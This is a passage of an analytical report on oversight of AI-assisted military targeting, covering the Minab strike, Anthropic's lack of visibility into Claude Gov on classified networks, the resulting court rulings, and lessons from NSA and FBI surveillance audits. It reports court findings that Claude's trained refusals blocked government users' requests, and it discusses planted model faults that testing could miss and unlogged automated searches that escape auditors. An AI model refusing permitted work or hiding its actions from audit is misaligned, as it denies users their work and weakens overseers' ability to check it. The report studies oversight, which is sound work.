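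| Authority | Full | Full for the Tornado; a mode setting removed it for the F/A-18 | Formal power to refuse | Commanders could have waited; staff's power to insist is unknown |

Most of these people could already refuse, so a clearer right to say no would have helped in few of the cases. More time would have helped the *Vincennes* crew, who had the right data in front of them. It would have helped an officer at Central Command much less if the officer had spent it rereading the DIA entry.

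The age of the error also matters. The crews in 1988 and 2003 were under fire and had to catch mistakes made minutes earlier. The Minab error was about ten years old, and dozens of people could have corrected it on an ordinary working day. Oversight at the moment of approval is a poor way to find such an old error, because by then all the information on the screen may be consistent with it.

### The hearing of September 16

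Critics made a broader argument to Congress at a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a House body that examines human rights but does not write laws. The commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses, including Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch and Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. All five came from universities, research institutes or advocacy groups, and none came from the Pentagon.

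Witnesses argued that human approval may not be enough to secure control, because AI increasingly identifies and recommends targets and shortens the time for a person to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). They applied this argument to decision support as well as to autonomous weapons.

Feldstein made a related criticism two months later in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). He said that commanders use targeting systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. An officer who reviews one target folder at a time can't correct that mistake, because the campaign could be failing even if every target is lawful and accurately described.

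In March, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, gave the Pentagon's public position that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", and said that AI helps leaders sift data and decide faster. Retired generals have defended the same position. David Deptula, who planned air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the process leading to a strike and AI that controls it. Joseph Votel favored using AI in target selection because it can go through data much faster than people.

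Cooper's statement covers only who makes the decision. The Post reports that approval usually comes from a three-star commander or someone more senior. If such a person approved the Minab target, Cooper's statement was true for that strike, and human approval still did not protect the school.

A better reply for the Pentagon is that people made terrible mistakes before they had AI support. In August 2021, for example, an American strike in Afghanistan killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after the military misidentified them. Nobody has shown that human approval works worse with AI support than without it. To show that it works better, the Pentagon would need error rates for both, and it has published neither.

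### Failures become public, but catches stay secret

All the cases above are failures or alleged failures, and they are not a random sample. When a targeteer notices a playground in a new image and takes the building off the list, there is no strike for reporters to investigate, and the folder remains classified. The public record therefore contains almost no examples of reviewers doing their job well, however often they do it.

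In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning false and reported it as a malfunction. He was right, but the story stayed secret until the 1990s. If he had believed the system and his superiors had acted on the warning, the whole world would have known within the hour.

Without a record of the errors reviewers caught, nobody can work out how good the reviewers are. Suppose reviewers in one campaign caught 490 of the 500 errors in the first list of targets, or 98 percent, while reviewers in another caught 10 of 20, or half. Ten wrong strikes go ahead in both campaigns, and an outsider who hears about all ten can't tell the excellent reviewers from the mediocre ones.

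Outsiders rarely hear about every mistaken strike. The Minab strike drew attention because the building was a school, more than 100 children died, and people filmed a type of missile that only one side in the war uses. A wrong strike on a warehouse with two night watchmen inside might never reach the news, and the military might record it as a success. Undiscovered mistakes like this make human approval look better than it is, while errors that reviewers catch without the public knowing make it look worse. Nobody outside the military can tell which effect is larger.

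Official investigations are also an incomplete record. Researchers at the Center for Civilians in Conflict and Columbia Law School reviewed more than 200 American military investigations into civilian harm, which Central Command had released after information requests. Two people involved in the review write in Just Security that they found numerous patterns and shortcomings. The collection is valuable for learning how strikes go wrong, but it includes only incidents that the military learned of, chose to investigate and later disclosed. It leaves out targets that a reviewer removed before a strike.

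Central Command could fill part of this gap for the Iran campaign, without naming any targets, by publishing how many nominated targets its reviewers rejected and how many of those they rejected because they found the database was wrong about what a building was. It doesn't seem to have released either number.

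## What can the developer see once its model runs on a classified network?

Anthropic made Claude, the language model that American targeting staff have used through Maven, but it could see almost none of that use. Once Claude was running on a classified network, Anthropic's engineers could not read the questions people asked it or its answers. Those engineers knew better than anyone how Claude tends to fail, and they worked outside the chain of command, so they might have noticed problems that military reviewers missed.

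The public knows this because Anthropic sued the Pentagon in March 2026 over a ban on its products, and both sides had to explain what the company could see and control. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts on August 27 in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). Many of them come from Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, who had an obvious interest in the outcome. But the government offered no evidence against Ramasamy's account of the technology and relied on part of it in its arguments.

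### From a commercial service to Claude Gov

On a commercial service, a user's request travels over the internet to a data center, where the developer's software can record it and score it for signs of misuse. If someone asks for help making a nerve agent, the software can block the answer, and staff can review the account and close it. The developer can also learn from ordinary errors. If thousands of people correct the same mistranslated word, engineers can train the next model to avoid the mistake. The developer doesn't see everything, because some business customers negotiate limits on what it keeps.

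Lin describes three layers of protection on the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic trains the model to behave in certain ways, runs safeguards that detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and requires users to agree to a usage policy. The safeguards give the company evidence of whether users are following the policy.

Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The training and the usage policy carry over to Claude Gov in modified form, but most of the monitoring does not.

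| | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov on Pentagon systems |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Anthropic's safeguards can examine them in real time | Anthropic cannot view them |
| Monitoring | Can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene | Records risk scores that Anthropic cannot read and that cannot block anything |
| Usage policy | Anthropic can act on breaches it detects | A contractual limit that Anthropic cannot enforce technically |
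| Control after release | Anthropic runs the service | Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down the model |
| New versions | Anthropic decides when to release them | The Pentagon and cloud providers test each one, and the Pentagon decides when to use it |

It is unclear who, if anyone, reads the risk scores. The scores might not reveal much about targeting anyway, because a prompt's score measures whether the request looks dangerous or improper. A request to rank the aircraft that could strike a warehouse is ordinary work for a targeting cell, and it looks the same whether the warehouse holds missile fuel or food.

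Anthropic saw so little even though the Pentagon had granted it a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Its role in deployment was only to hand over the model, and nobody had assigned it to monitor what happened next.

### What testing can and can't replace

Before a new Claude model goes into use, the Pentagon and the cloud providers test it with prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with earlier results and with what people would say. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests, though it responds to the Pentagon's questions and requests. The tests are a real check by someone other than the developer. A deployed model does not change by itself, so analysts use the same version that passed.

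A model can pass a test and still fail many times a day when analysts use it heavily. Suppose it answers 1,000 test prompts without a mistake. Its true failure rate could still be 0.3 percent, because a model that fails that often has about a 5 percent chance of passing all 1,000. At that rate, it would get about 30 prompts wrong a day if analysts sent it 10,000 similar ones. Real prompts may also be harder than the test prompts, and testing before release cannot reveal what people will later use the model to do.

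### Three things that go wrong in the dark

The developer can miss breaches of its usage policy. Anthropic's policy for Pentagon work prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. If a unit had connected Claude to a weapon and let it choose targets, Anthropic would have had to learn of it from the integrator, an official or a reporter. The integrator had also agreed to the policy, but reporting a breach would have meant reporting its own customer.

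Failures may also never reach the people who could fix them. In the intercepted call, a man's word for oil could mean cooking oil or fuel. If Claude always chose "fuel", an analyst would have to notice the problem, describe it without revealing the call, and pass the description through the integrator to Anthropic. Anthropic would then have to train a complete replacement model rather than send a small correction, and the Pentagon would have to test that model. The integrator might manage a temporary fix, such as an instruction to show both meanings.

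According to Ramasamy, Anthropic "only ever received positive feedback" about Claude's performance from its government customers, apart from the argument over usage limits. Claude may well have performed superbly, but the feedback would look the same if customers reported few of the problems they had with it, and Anthropic had no records to distinguish the two cases.

The secrecy also prevents anyone outside the government from confirming public claims about the model. Published accounts differ on whether Claude proposed the first day's targets in Iran, and Anthropic could not settle this from its own logs. It also could not have established whether Claude had handled the outdated entry for the school at Minab. Nor can the company prove that anybody obeyed its two prohibitions, although it can prove that they were in the contract.

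Better visibility would not let the developer catch every error. Anthropic's engineers have no special knowledge of buildings in Iran, so they would have had no reason to question a log of sensible answers based on a wrong database entry. They would be most useful for finding uses that the contract forbids and model faults that recur across many cases.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

The dispute began in the fall of 2025, when the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil and asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic had already permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, and it agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions. It kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave,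 and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. By Anthropic's undisputed account, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had other suppliers who would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, giving the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the same day that he would designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that lets the government shut a company out of sensitive contracts. He formally applied it in early March under two laws, so the case went to two courts.

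Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims under one of those laws. She accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own supplier, but found that officials had punished Anthropic for publicly criticizing them, had not given it a proper chance to respond first, and had misused a law about sabotage. She thought their conduct was hard to reconcile with real fear. For instance, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close".

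The Pentagon's original reasoning also depended on access that Anthropic didn't have. In a March 2 memo, Michael warned that the company might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. By the summer the government had largely abandoned that claim, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Anthropic's inability to reach a deployed model helped it win, but it also means the developer can't monitor how the model is used.

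### Why the appeals court disagreed

On September 25 the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas focused on what Anthropic builds into Claude before delivery. The company trains Claude to follow a set of principles and to refuse certain tasks, such as making biological weapons. Katsas wrote that these restrictions had stopped Claude "on more than one occasion" from doing what government users asked.

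A developer can therefore influence a classified system it cannot see, because it shapes each new version of the model. Katsas had hinted at this reasoning in May, when he told the lawyers to forget the "kill switch in real time" and consider that the model was unpredictable, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the majority concluded the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to prevent national security uses. The majority's larger worry was that "overly constrained" models could shut down unexpectedly and make important operations fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

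The courts disagreed partly because the two laws are worded differently. The law before Lin covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or "subvert" a system, while the one before Katsas covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage or "manipulate" it. The majority read "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging or controlling something, with no bad motive required, Burke Kappler explains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), published by CCIA, a technology trade group that had backed Anthropic in court. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress had meant deliberate subversion by deception. She objected that the majority's reading would make a contractor a security risk for being willing and able to enforce its own contract.

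The courts also gave different weight to the same incidents. The best-documented refusals came in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency. Lin notes that the agency was using commercial Claude instead of Claude Gov. Once Anthropic found out about the problem, it worked with the agency and its partners to fix it. Katsas also mentions a recent dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude to be used in an overseas military operation. Lin found that an Anthropic executive had raised a question about the operation with a software supplier, that nobody had tried to stop anything, and that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that the company did not object.

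Lin makes the stronger argument on whether Anthropic was likely to sabotage anything. She pointed out that the Pentagon tests every new version and decides when to install it, and that the government had offered no evidence that these tests would miss a planted fault. But Katsas's concern about future versions is reasonable, because testers can miss a behavior that appears only in rare situations, and a commander can't be sure in advance how a model will respond to a request nobody has tried.

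This uncertainty applies to every supplier. During the argument, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The Pentagon could replace Claude with a model from another company, perhaps one it trusts more, but that model would also be a black box. If judges and generals agree that these models are unpredictable, somebody should monitor how they behave in use.

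Neither ruling is necessarily final. The government's appeal against an earlier order by Lin has been on hold while the courts waited for the Washington decision. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case, which Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicts that the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive. The court does not seem to have decided by early December. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems.

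### Did Anthropic want a veto?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Michael's evidence was a meeting on December 4, 2025, at which, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the two prohibitions. An officer would understandably dislike that, because if missiles were on their way and the best available defense needed an exception, people could die before a company executive answered the call.

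Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute filed a brief supporting the Pentagon. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he argues more broadly that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over its lawful uses.

Anthropic answers that setting limits in a contract is different from having a say in operations. The Pentagon knew about the two prohibitions from the start and worked under them for about two years. It could buy from another supplier, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it "has never challenged" the Pentagon's right to choose its contractors. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any role in operational decisions beyond the two prohibitions, and she treated the proposed phone call as an offer to relax them.

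The word "veto" lumps together three different powers. A remote switch would let a company stop a system during a battle, but Anthropic had no such switch. A contractual prohibition stops only people who choose to obey it, and Anthropic couldn't find out whether they did. A refusal that the company trains into the model can stop a user without anyone at the company knowing. The Pentagon's complaint is strongest when applied to trained refusals. But these are a crude way to enforce a usage policy, because a request to rank ten targets may read the same whether an officer will study the list for an hour or a program will send it straight to a drone.

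The proposed phone call came closest to a true veto, because an officer who followed the contract would have had to wait for an answer. A better design would have settled the likely exceptions in advance. The two sides were exchanging draft wording until March 4, so they may have been close to a design like that.

### What OpenAI and Google agreed to

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In its published summary, OpenAI promises more involvement than Anthropic had. Its models run only in the cloud, not on devices such as drones. OpenAI operates its own safety layer (software that screens the model's inputs and outputs), and staff with security clearances stay involved. The company said this would let it check for itself that the Pentagon respected its limits, which resemble Anthropic's.

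Running a model in the cloud, as Claude Gov also did, doesn't by itself let the developer see anything. The developer's oversight depends on who operates the safety layer, who reads its results and whether they can act on them. OpenAI's published terms don't settle whether its cleared staff can read individual prompts, how many of them there are, or what they may tell colleagues who have no clearance. It is unclear whether a cleared engineer who saw the model choosing targets without human review could block the requests or even report them to OpenAI's chief executive.

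The contract wording that OpenAI released bars using the models to independently direct autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 does not require a human in the loop, so this clause may prohibit little that the Pentagon had not already ruled out, and the Pentagon can rewrite its policy.

Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" in a memo to Anthropic's staff that leaked to the press and later entered the court record. He runs a competitor that had just lost the work, so the remark is weak evidence about OpenAI's software, which outsiders have had no chance to inspect. But his doubt is reasonable, because a filter, like a trained refusal, works from the text of a request and usually can't detect what people will do with the answer.

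Techdirt, a technology news site critical of the deal, argues that the debate over contract wording hides a larger problem. It cites a transcript, obtained by CNBC, of a staff meeting where OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed recent military operations and told employees, "You don't get to weigh in on that." Altman's position fits the Pentagon's demand that suppliers stay out of operational decisions. It also suggests that cleared staff might notice a troubling use and have no recognized way to object. Some OpenAI and Google employees supported Anthropic in court, in a personal capacity.

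Google has published less about its terms. Press reports in April described a contract that allows any lawful government use and gives the company no right to veto operations. It is unclear whether Google, or the other model makers among the eight companies that the Pentagon announced in May, can see how their models are used. Anthropic's lack of access could therefore be typical or unusual.

### Could a company see without being able to stop?

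Memorandum 11 requires that no company be able to disable or change a system that troops depend on without the government's approval. Based on Lin's findings, Claude Gov already met this requirement. The rule could affect OpenAI more. If OpenAI's safety layer can block requests, updating that layer changes what the system will do, so the company would presumably need permission first. OpenAI described its arrangement before the memorandum existed, and the public does not know whether the company has since had to change it.

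Because the ban covers only disabling and changing a system, a developer could have read-only access to logs without breaking it. For example, a cleared engineer could review a sample of prompts inside a government building. But the memorandum does not give developers a right to such access, so the government decides whether to allow it. The classified annex or the unpublished governance policy might also restrict it.

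The Pentagon would have good reasons to hesitate. Prompts can reveal targets, sources and plans. Even a count of prompts could reveal a coming attack if questions about one country tripled the week before. Every additional reader could also leak the information. But some ways of sharing information would expose much less than others.

There is also a political objection, that a company able to see how its model is used will eventually try to stop uses it dislikes. In his March memo, Michael listed the Anthropic executive's question about a military operation among the reasons for treating the company as a threat. Officials so alarmed by one question may expect a developer with access to the logs to ask many more, and to threaten to withhold the next model if it dislikes the answers.

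Still, a supplier can help find faults while commanders keep their authority. Makers of military jet engines receive data about failures but have no say over where the aircraft fly. The comparison has limits, because prompts reveal far more than engine temperatures. The Pentagon would also benefit from the developer's help, because it can't repair a language model itself and depends on the developer for the next version.

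Read-only access would inform the developer but leave it dependent on its customer. A company that wants its contract renewed has a motive to play down its model's failures, and one that finds a forbidden use has to decide whether to complain. Anthropic told the court that the measures against it could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Other suppliers have seen that figure, and trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment. By the tests set out earlier, a developer has more skill than almost any other reviewer, but it fails on authority if objecting would hurt its business.

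## Who inside government can audit classified AI, and how well has such auditing worked?

Anthropic cannot see how the Pentagon uses Claude, so checking falls to officials with security clearances. Several government bodies could do part of it, but none seems to have published an audit of how often people catch errors made by AI targeting software. The best evidence on auditing secret systems comes from surveillance, where government lawyers and a special court found that the National Security Agency (NSA) and the FBI had extensively violated the rules for searching phone records and intercepted messages. The FBI's improper searches later fell sharply, but this took years, and auditors overlooked one search tool for a decade.

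### Who has the clearance to look

| Body | What it can demand | Known work on AI decision support |
|---|---|---|
| Commanders and their lawyers | Any record or witness under their command | Investigations after strikes, including Minab |
| Civilian-harm staff | Strike records, if the commander cooperates | Advice on protecting civilians, but no known audit of the software |
| Operational test office | Test plans and data for the programs it oversees | No published test of how well users catch Maven's errors |
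| Chief Digital and AI Office | Test results for AI it buys or runs | General guidance on testing AI |
| Pentagon inspector general | Nearly all Pentagon records, unless the secretary blocks an inquiry | A 2022 review of how Project Maven managed its contracts |
| Government Accountability Office | Most Pentagon records, though it can't sue for those on foreign intelligence | Reports on how the Pentagon buys AI |
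| Congressional committees | Documents and testimony, by subpoena if necessary | Hearings, briefings and draft rules |
| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court | Explanations and compliance reports on surveillance it has authorized | None on targeting |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Records of counterterrorism programs that affect privacy | None on targeting |

Commanders have the fullest access, but they are checking their own operations. American law protects the right of military lawyers to give independent advice, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force in February 2025, which may have made other military lawyers more careful about objecting.

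The test office is more independent, because it reports to Congress as well as to the secretary. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to shrink from 94 people to 46, saying it duplicated other work. *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026), by the Brennan Center, a legal research institute in New York, notes this cut and says the Pentagon also shut down most of its civilian protection work. It repeats a report that in 2024 Maven's algorithms correctly identified a tank about 60 percent of the time in good weather and 30 percent in snow. Those models have probably improved a great deal since, but no official body seems to have published newer figures.

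The Chief Digital and AI Office knows the technology well. However, its head, Cameron Stanley, promotes Maven in public, so the office would be judging a program it wants to succeed.

All these officials are under time pressure. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy requires the department to adopt leading AI models within 30 days of their release. It also created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive testing requirements not set by statute. Kane and Chaudhry think removing barriers was overdue, but point out that the Pentagon has not expanded its evaluation staff, equipment or legal capacity to match its longer list of AI suppliers.

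Internal checks can still find serious faults. In 2025 the Army warned that a battlefield communications system from Palantir and Anduril was a "black box" and that nobody could tell whether unauthorized users had accessed its data. The Army has apparently dealt with the problem, according to the Brennan Center.

Inspectors general can investigate without a commander's permission, but President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others in January 2025. In September 2025, a federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone. The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, is better protected because only Congress can remove its head. It has mostly examined how the Pentagon buys and plans for AI, rather than whether officers notice when AI labels something incorrectly.

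Congress has the broadest powers, including control of the budget, but the Brennan Center judges that it has done very little about military AI. Democrats take over both chambers in January 2027, so new committee chairs will decide what to subpoena.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board should have five members from both parties. In January 2025 Trump removed its Democratic members, leaving one Republican. The staff could continue existing projects, but The Record reports that the board could no longer open new ones. A judge ruled the removals illegal. But the D.C. Circuit (2025) reasoned that the Supreme Court had temporarily let similar removals stand, even where a board might lose its quorum.

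### Buying rules with no gate for human oversight

An auditor needs a standard to compare a program's practice with, such as a test plan the program was required to write. The Pentagon buys much of its software under rules called the Software Acquisition Pathway. Those rules require a program office to produce several planning documents, including a test strategy and a cybersecurity strategy, and to pass reviews before development begins.

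In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) checked how well these rules would work for AI. They invented a program that combines imagery, radar and signals intelligence to recommend targets to a human operator and, for comparison, an ordinary program that plans fuel-efficient flights. They took both through the planning phase and rated the guidance as explicit, partial or absent on each of five subjects, including human oversight.

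The rules handled general cybersecurity well but gave weaker guidance, or none, on training data, on tracing which version of a model did what, and on when to retrain a model. Controls for human oversight were in supplemental documents, not in the paperwork and reviews the pathway uses, so each program office has to interpret them for itself. An office could apparently pass every required review without showing that an operator would have time to check a model's recommendation.

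The study covers the rules as of November 2025 and one invented program, so it can't show what Maven's managers do. A conscientious office might follow all the supplemental guidance, but the Barrier Removal Board can waive guidance that no statute requires. Years later, an inspector might find no document showing how a program planned for human oversight. Lugo and Davis recommend adding a branch for AI to the pathway, with more specific documents.

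### The NSA's alert list

From May 2006 the surveillance court allowed the NSA to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what the callers said. The court allowed searches only with phone numbers that the NSA reasonably suspected, based on facts it could state, were linked to a terrorist group.

The NSA also kept an "alert list" of numbers. Every day, software compared newly arrived records with the list and alerted analysts when a listed number appeared. On January 9, 2009, Justice Department lawyers learned of this process at a briefing and realized that many of the numbers had never met the test. They notified the court six days later. Only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers then on the list, about 11 percent, had met the test.

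The NSA's defense resembles an argument made in the debate about targeting. The agency said the software only flagged numbers, because analysts did not investigate an alert further until a person had approved the number. It also said its staff had believed the test applied to searches of stored records and not to the scanning of new ones. Judge Reggie Walton replied that this reading "strains credulity".

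The NSA had also assured the court in earlier reports that the listed numbers met the test. It later explained that no single person there had a complete technical understanding of the system. On March 2 Walton ordered the agency to get the court's approval for each search, unless someone's life was in imminent danger. The court lifted that requirement in September, after the NSA reviewed its systems. The public learned of the case only in 2013, after Edward Snowden's leaks.

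The court's rule was clear, but the NSA broke it for more than two and a half years because the judges knew only what the agency told them. A log of searches would not necessarily have exposed the problem, since the NSA did not think of the daily scan as a search. The lawyers discovered it when the staff explained how the software worked. An auditor of Maven would need to understand that system just as well.

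### The FBI's searches under Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allowed agencies to obtain foreigners' messages from American companies without an individual warrant if the foreigners were abroad. The collection includes messages between these foreigners and Americans. Analysts may search it for an American's name, phone number or email address, but they must keep the search narrow and have a specific factual basis for believing it is reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence.

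For years FBI staff often ignored or misunderstood this standard. In March 2017 they ran more than 70,000 searches connected with security reviews of people who needed access to FBI buildings, according to the encyclopedia article *FBI Section 702 query violations*. A court opinion released in 2023 described more than 278,000 improper searches over several years. One set of searches covered 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, although Justice Department lawyers thought only eight of the search terms had a good enough link to foreign activity.

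The lawyers found such cases by sampling. They usually visited 20 to 30 FBI field offices a year and read about 90 days of search records at each. They reached some smaller offices only every four years, according to the *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) by the staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB). The lawyers reported their findings to the court.

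The FBI then changed its software and its rules, and Congress wrote most of the changes into law in April 2024. The table combines the board's figures for 2021 and 2022 with later ones from ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report Regarding Use of National Security Surveillance Authorities* (2026).

| Period | FBI searches about Americans | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2021 | 3,171,012 | Searches included Section 702 data unless the user opted out |
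| Second half of 2021 | 223,041 | Users had to opt in; lawyers had to approve batches of 100 or more searches |
| 2022 | 119,383 | Yearly training; senior approval for searches about politicians, journalists and religious figures |
| 2023 | 57,094 | A written reason before each search; penalties for repeated mistakes |
| 2024 | 5,518 | Approval before every search about an American; the Justice Department audits them all |
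| 2025 | 7,413 | No major new rule |

The count has fallen 94 percent since 2022. The larger drop during 2021 overstates the change, because nearly all of the early total came from one user who ran huge batches of searches for possible victims of a Russian cyber threat. The counts from 2022 onward also leave out duplicates. The reforms came so close together that nobody can say how much the new default, the training and the approvals each achieved.

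The remaining searches seem to follow the rules. In the year after the 2024 law, the Justice Department found 98.7 percent of them compliant. *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), an official summary, gives 98.9 percent, which would mean about 80 improper searches among the 7,413 in 2025. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (2025) also thought the FBI's practice was improving. Earlier compliance rates are hard to compare because they came from small samples. In one six-month sample, 5.3 percent of searches broke the rules, but excluding one confused analyst's searches would have lowered the figure to 1.6 percent.

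Fewer searches are not always better. PCLOB reports that some FBI staff may avoid useful searches because of paperwork, audit fatigue or fear of punishment for an honest mistake. Justice Department lawyers have heard that some staff read the data by hand instead, which would be slow and would leave no search to audit. Supporters and critics of the program disagree about how to interpret the figures, according to CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit — and can’t explain* (2026).

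### The searches that nobody counted

The FBI's figures are also incomplete. Since 2014, one of its main systems had included a filter that let analysts select one person from a list of people in contact with a foreign target. The FBI regarded this as sorting results, so the software didn't log it as a search or require a reason or approval. Justice Department lawyers noticed the filter during a field office review in August 2024. Six months later they concluded that each use ran a new search and told the FBI to turn the filter off. The FBI rebuilt it to record every use and then turned it back on.

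PCLOB's staff think the harm to privacy was probably minimal, because the filter nearly always showed messages that the analyst had already retrieved. The Brennan Center calls the filter's use a systemic violation of the 2024 law. PCLOB has the better argument about what analysts learned from the filter. But nobody can reconstruct how often analysts used it, so the low total for 2024 leaves out an unknown number of searches.

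Each of Agent Network's continuous scans may involve many small searches that no person typed. If the designers treat those searches as background processing and don't log them, an auditor could read every user query and still see almost nothing of what the software did.

The same kind of dispute arose again in March 2026, when the surveillance court objected to tools that agencies had built to help analysts process messages, according to New York Times reporting relayed by The American Prospect (2026). The Justice Department is appealing, the Daily Caller News Foundation reports.

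### What happens to Section 702 now

Congress let Section 702 expire on June 12, 2026, but collection continues. Authorizations that the court had already granted last until their own expiry dates, and the court still oversees them (Congressional Research Service, *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal*, 2026). The current authorization runs until March 17, 2027 (Sledge, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, 2026). After that, the government would generally need a separate court order for each target.

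Senior members of the intelligence committees want to renew FISA Section 702 before the new Congress meets. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defense bill. In mid-November, negotiators had not decided whether to do this (*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, 2026). Senator Ron Wyden and privacy groups want any renewal to require a warrant before an agency searches for an American's messages. One federal district court has held that the Constitution requires such a warrant (Congressional Research Service, *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement*).

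### Four steps that made the audits work

The auditing of the FBI depended on a chain of four steps.

1. **The software kept a record.** It stored the search term, the date, the user's name and, later, a written reason.
2. **Lawyers from outside the FBI read the records.** They looked at ordinary searches that nobody had complained about, so they could find mistakes that had caused no scandal.
3. **A judge could impose conditions.** The surveillance court has to approve the program every year, and ODNI notes that it can end, change or limit the government's authority if it is dissatisfied with the agencies' compliance.
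4. **The government published some of the results.** Court opinions and yearly counts, even with passages blacked out, gave Congress the evidence for the 2024 law.

Each step depended on the one before it. The lawyers could not sample uses of the filter because the software had not recorded them. Walton could do nothing about the alert list until the lawyers told him how it worked. Publication was often slow, and the court's March 2026 order was still secret when Congress let the law expire in June.

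According to PCLOB, the FBI has only seven internal auditors, who each week check every search about an American. In 2025 they checked about 143 searches a week, or 20 per auditor, in addition to their other work. At that rate, checking 5,000 of Maven's targets a day would take more than 1,700 auditors. Checking only the 13,000 targets of the Iran campaign as they came in would have taken about 117. Auditors of targeting would therefore have to rely on samples, as the Justice Department did for years.

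### Would this work for targeting?

The FBI's searches were easier to audit than targeting would be, mainly because the agent must write down the reason for a search. A lawyer can read that reason months later and judge whether it met the standard, even if the search found nothing. A target recommendation may come with no reasons, or with an explanation from the model that doesn't reflect how it produced the recommendation, and the officer's approval may add only a name and a time to the record.

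The comparison works better for planned targets than for targets that turn up during an operation, which have thinner folders. An auditor could read the folder for the possible missile-fuel warehouse and see whether anyone had checked the old database entry against a newer source, even if nobody ever learned what the building held.

No American court supervises strikes, either. The NSA and the FBI needed the surveillance court's approval to continue a program, but nobody outside the executive branch has to approve Maven each year. Congress could attach conditions to Maven's budget, but a committee can't examine individual cases as regularly as the Justice Department's lawyers did. An agency can delete messages it should not have collected, whereas an auditor who finds a wrong strike can only help prevent the next one.

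Defenders of the present system can reply that a court would be too slow for war and that commanders have stronger powers than any judge. A commander who hears that Maven is mislabeling buildings can stop using that function within the hour. Walton took more than six weeks to restrict the NSA after the lawyers notified him, and the FBI's filter stayed on for six months after the lawyers first noticed it. Military investigators can also interview the people involved within days and examine evidence they could never show in open court. Within two weeks of the Minab strike, a preliminary military assessment found the United States at fault.

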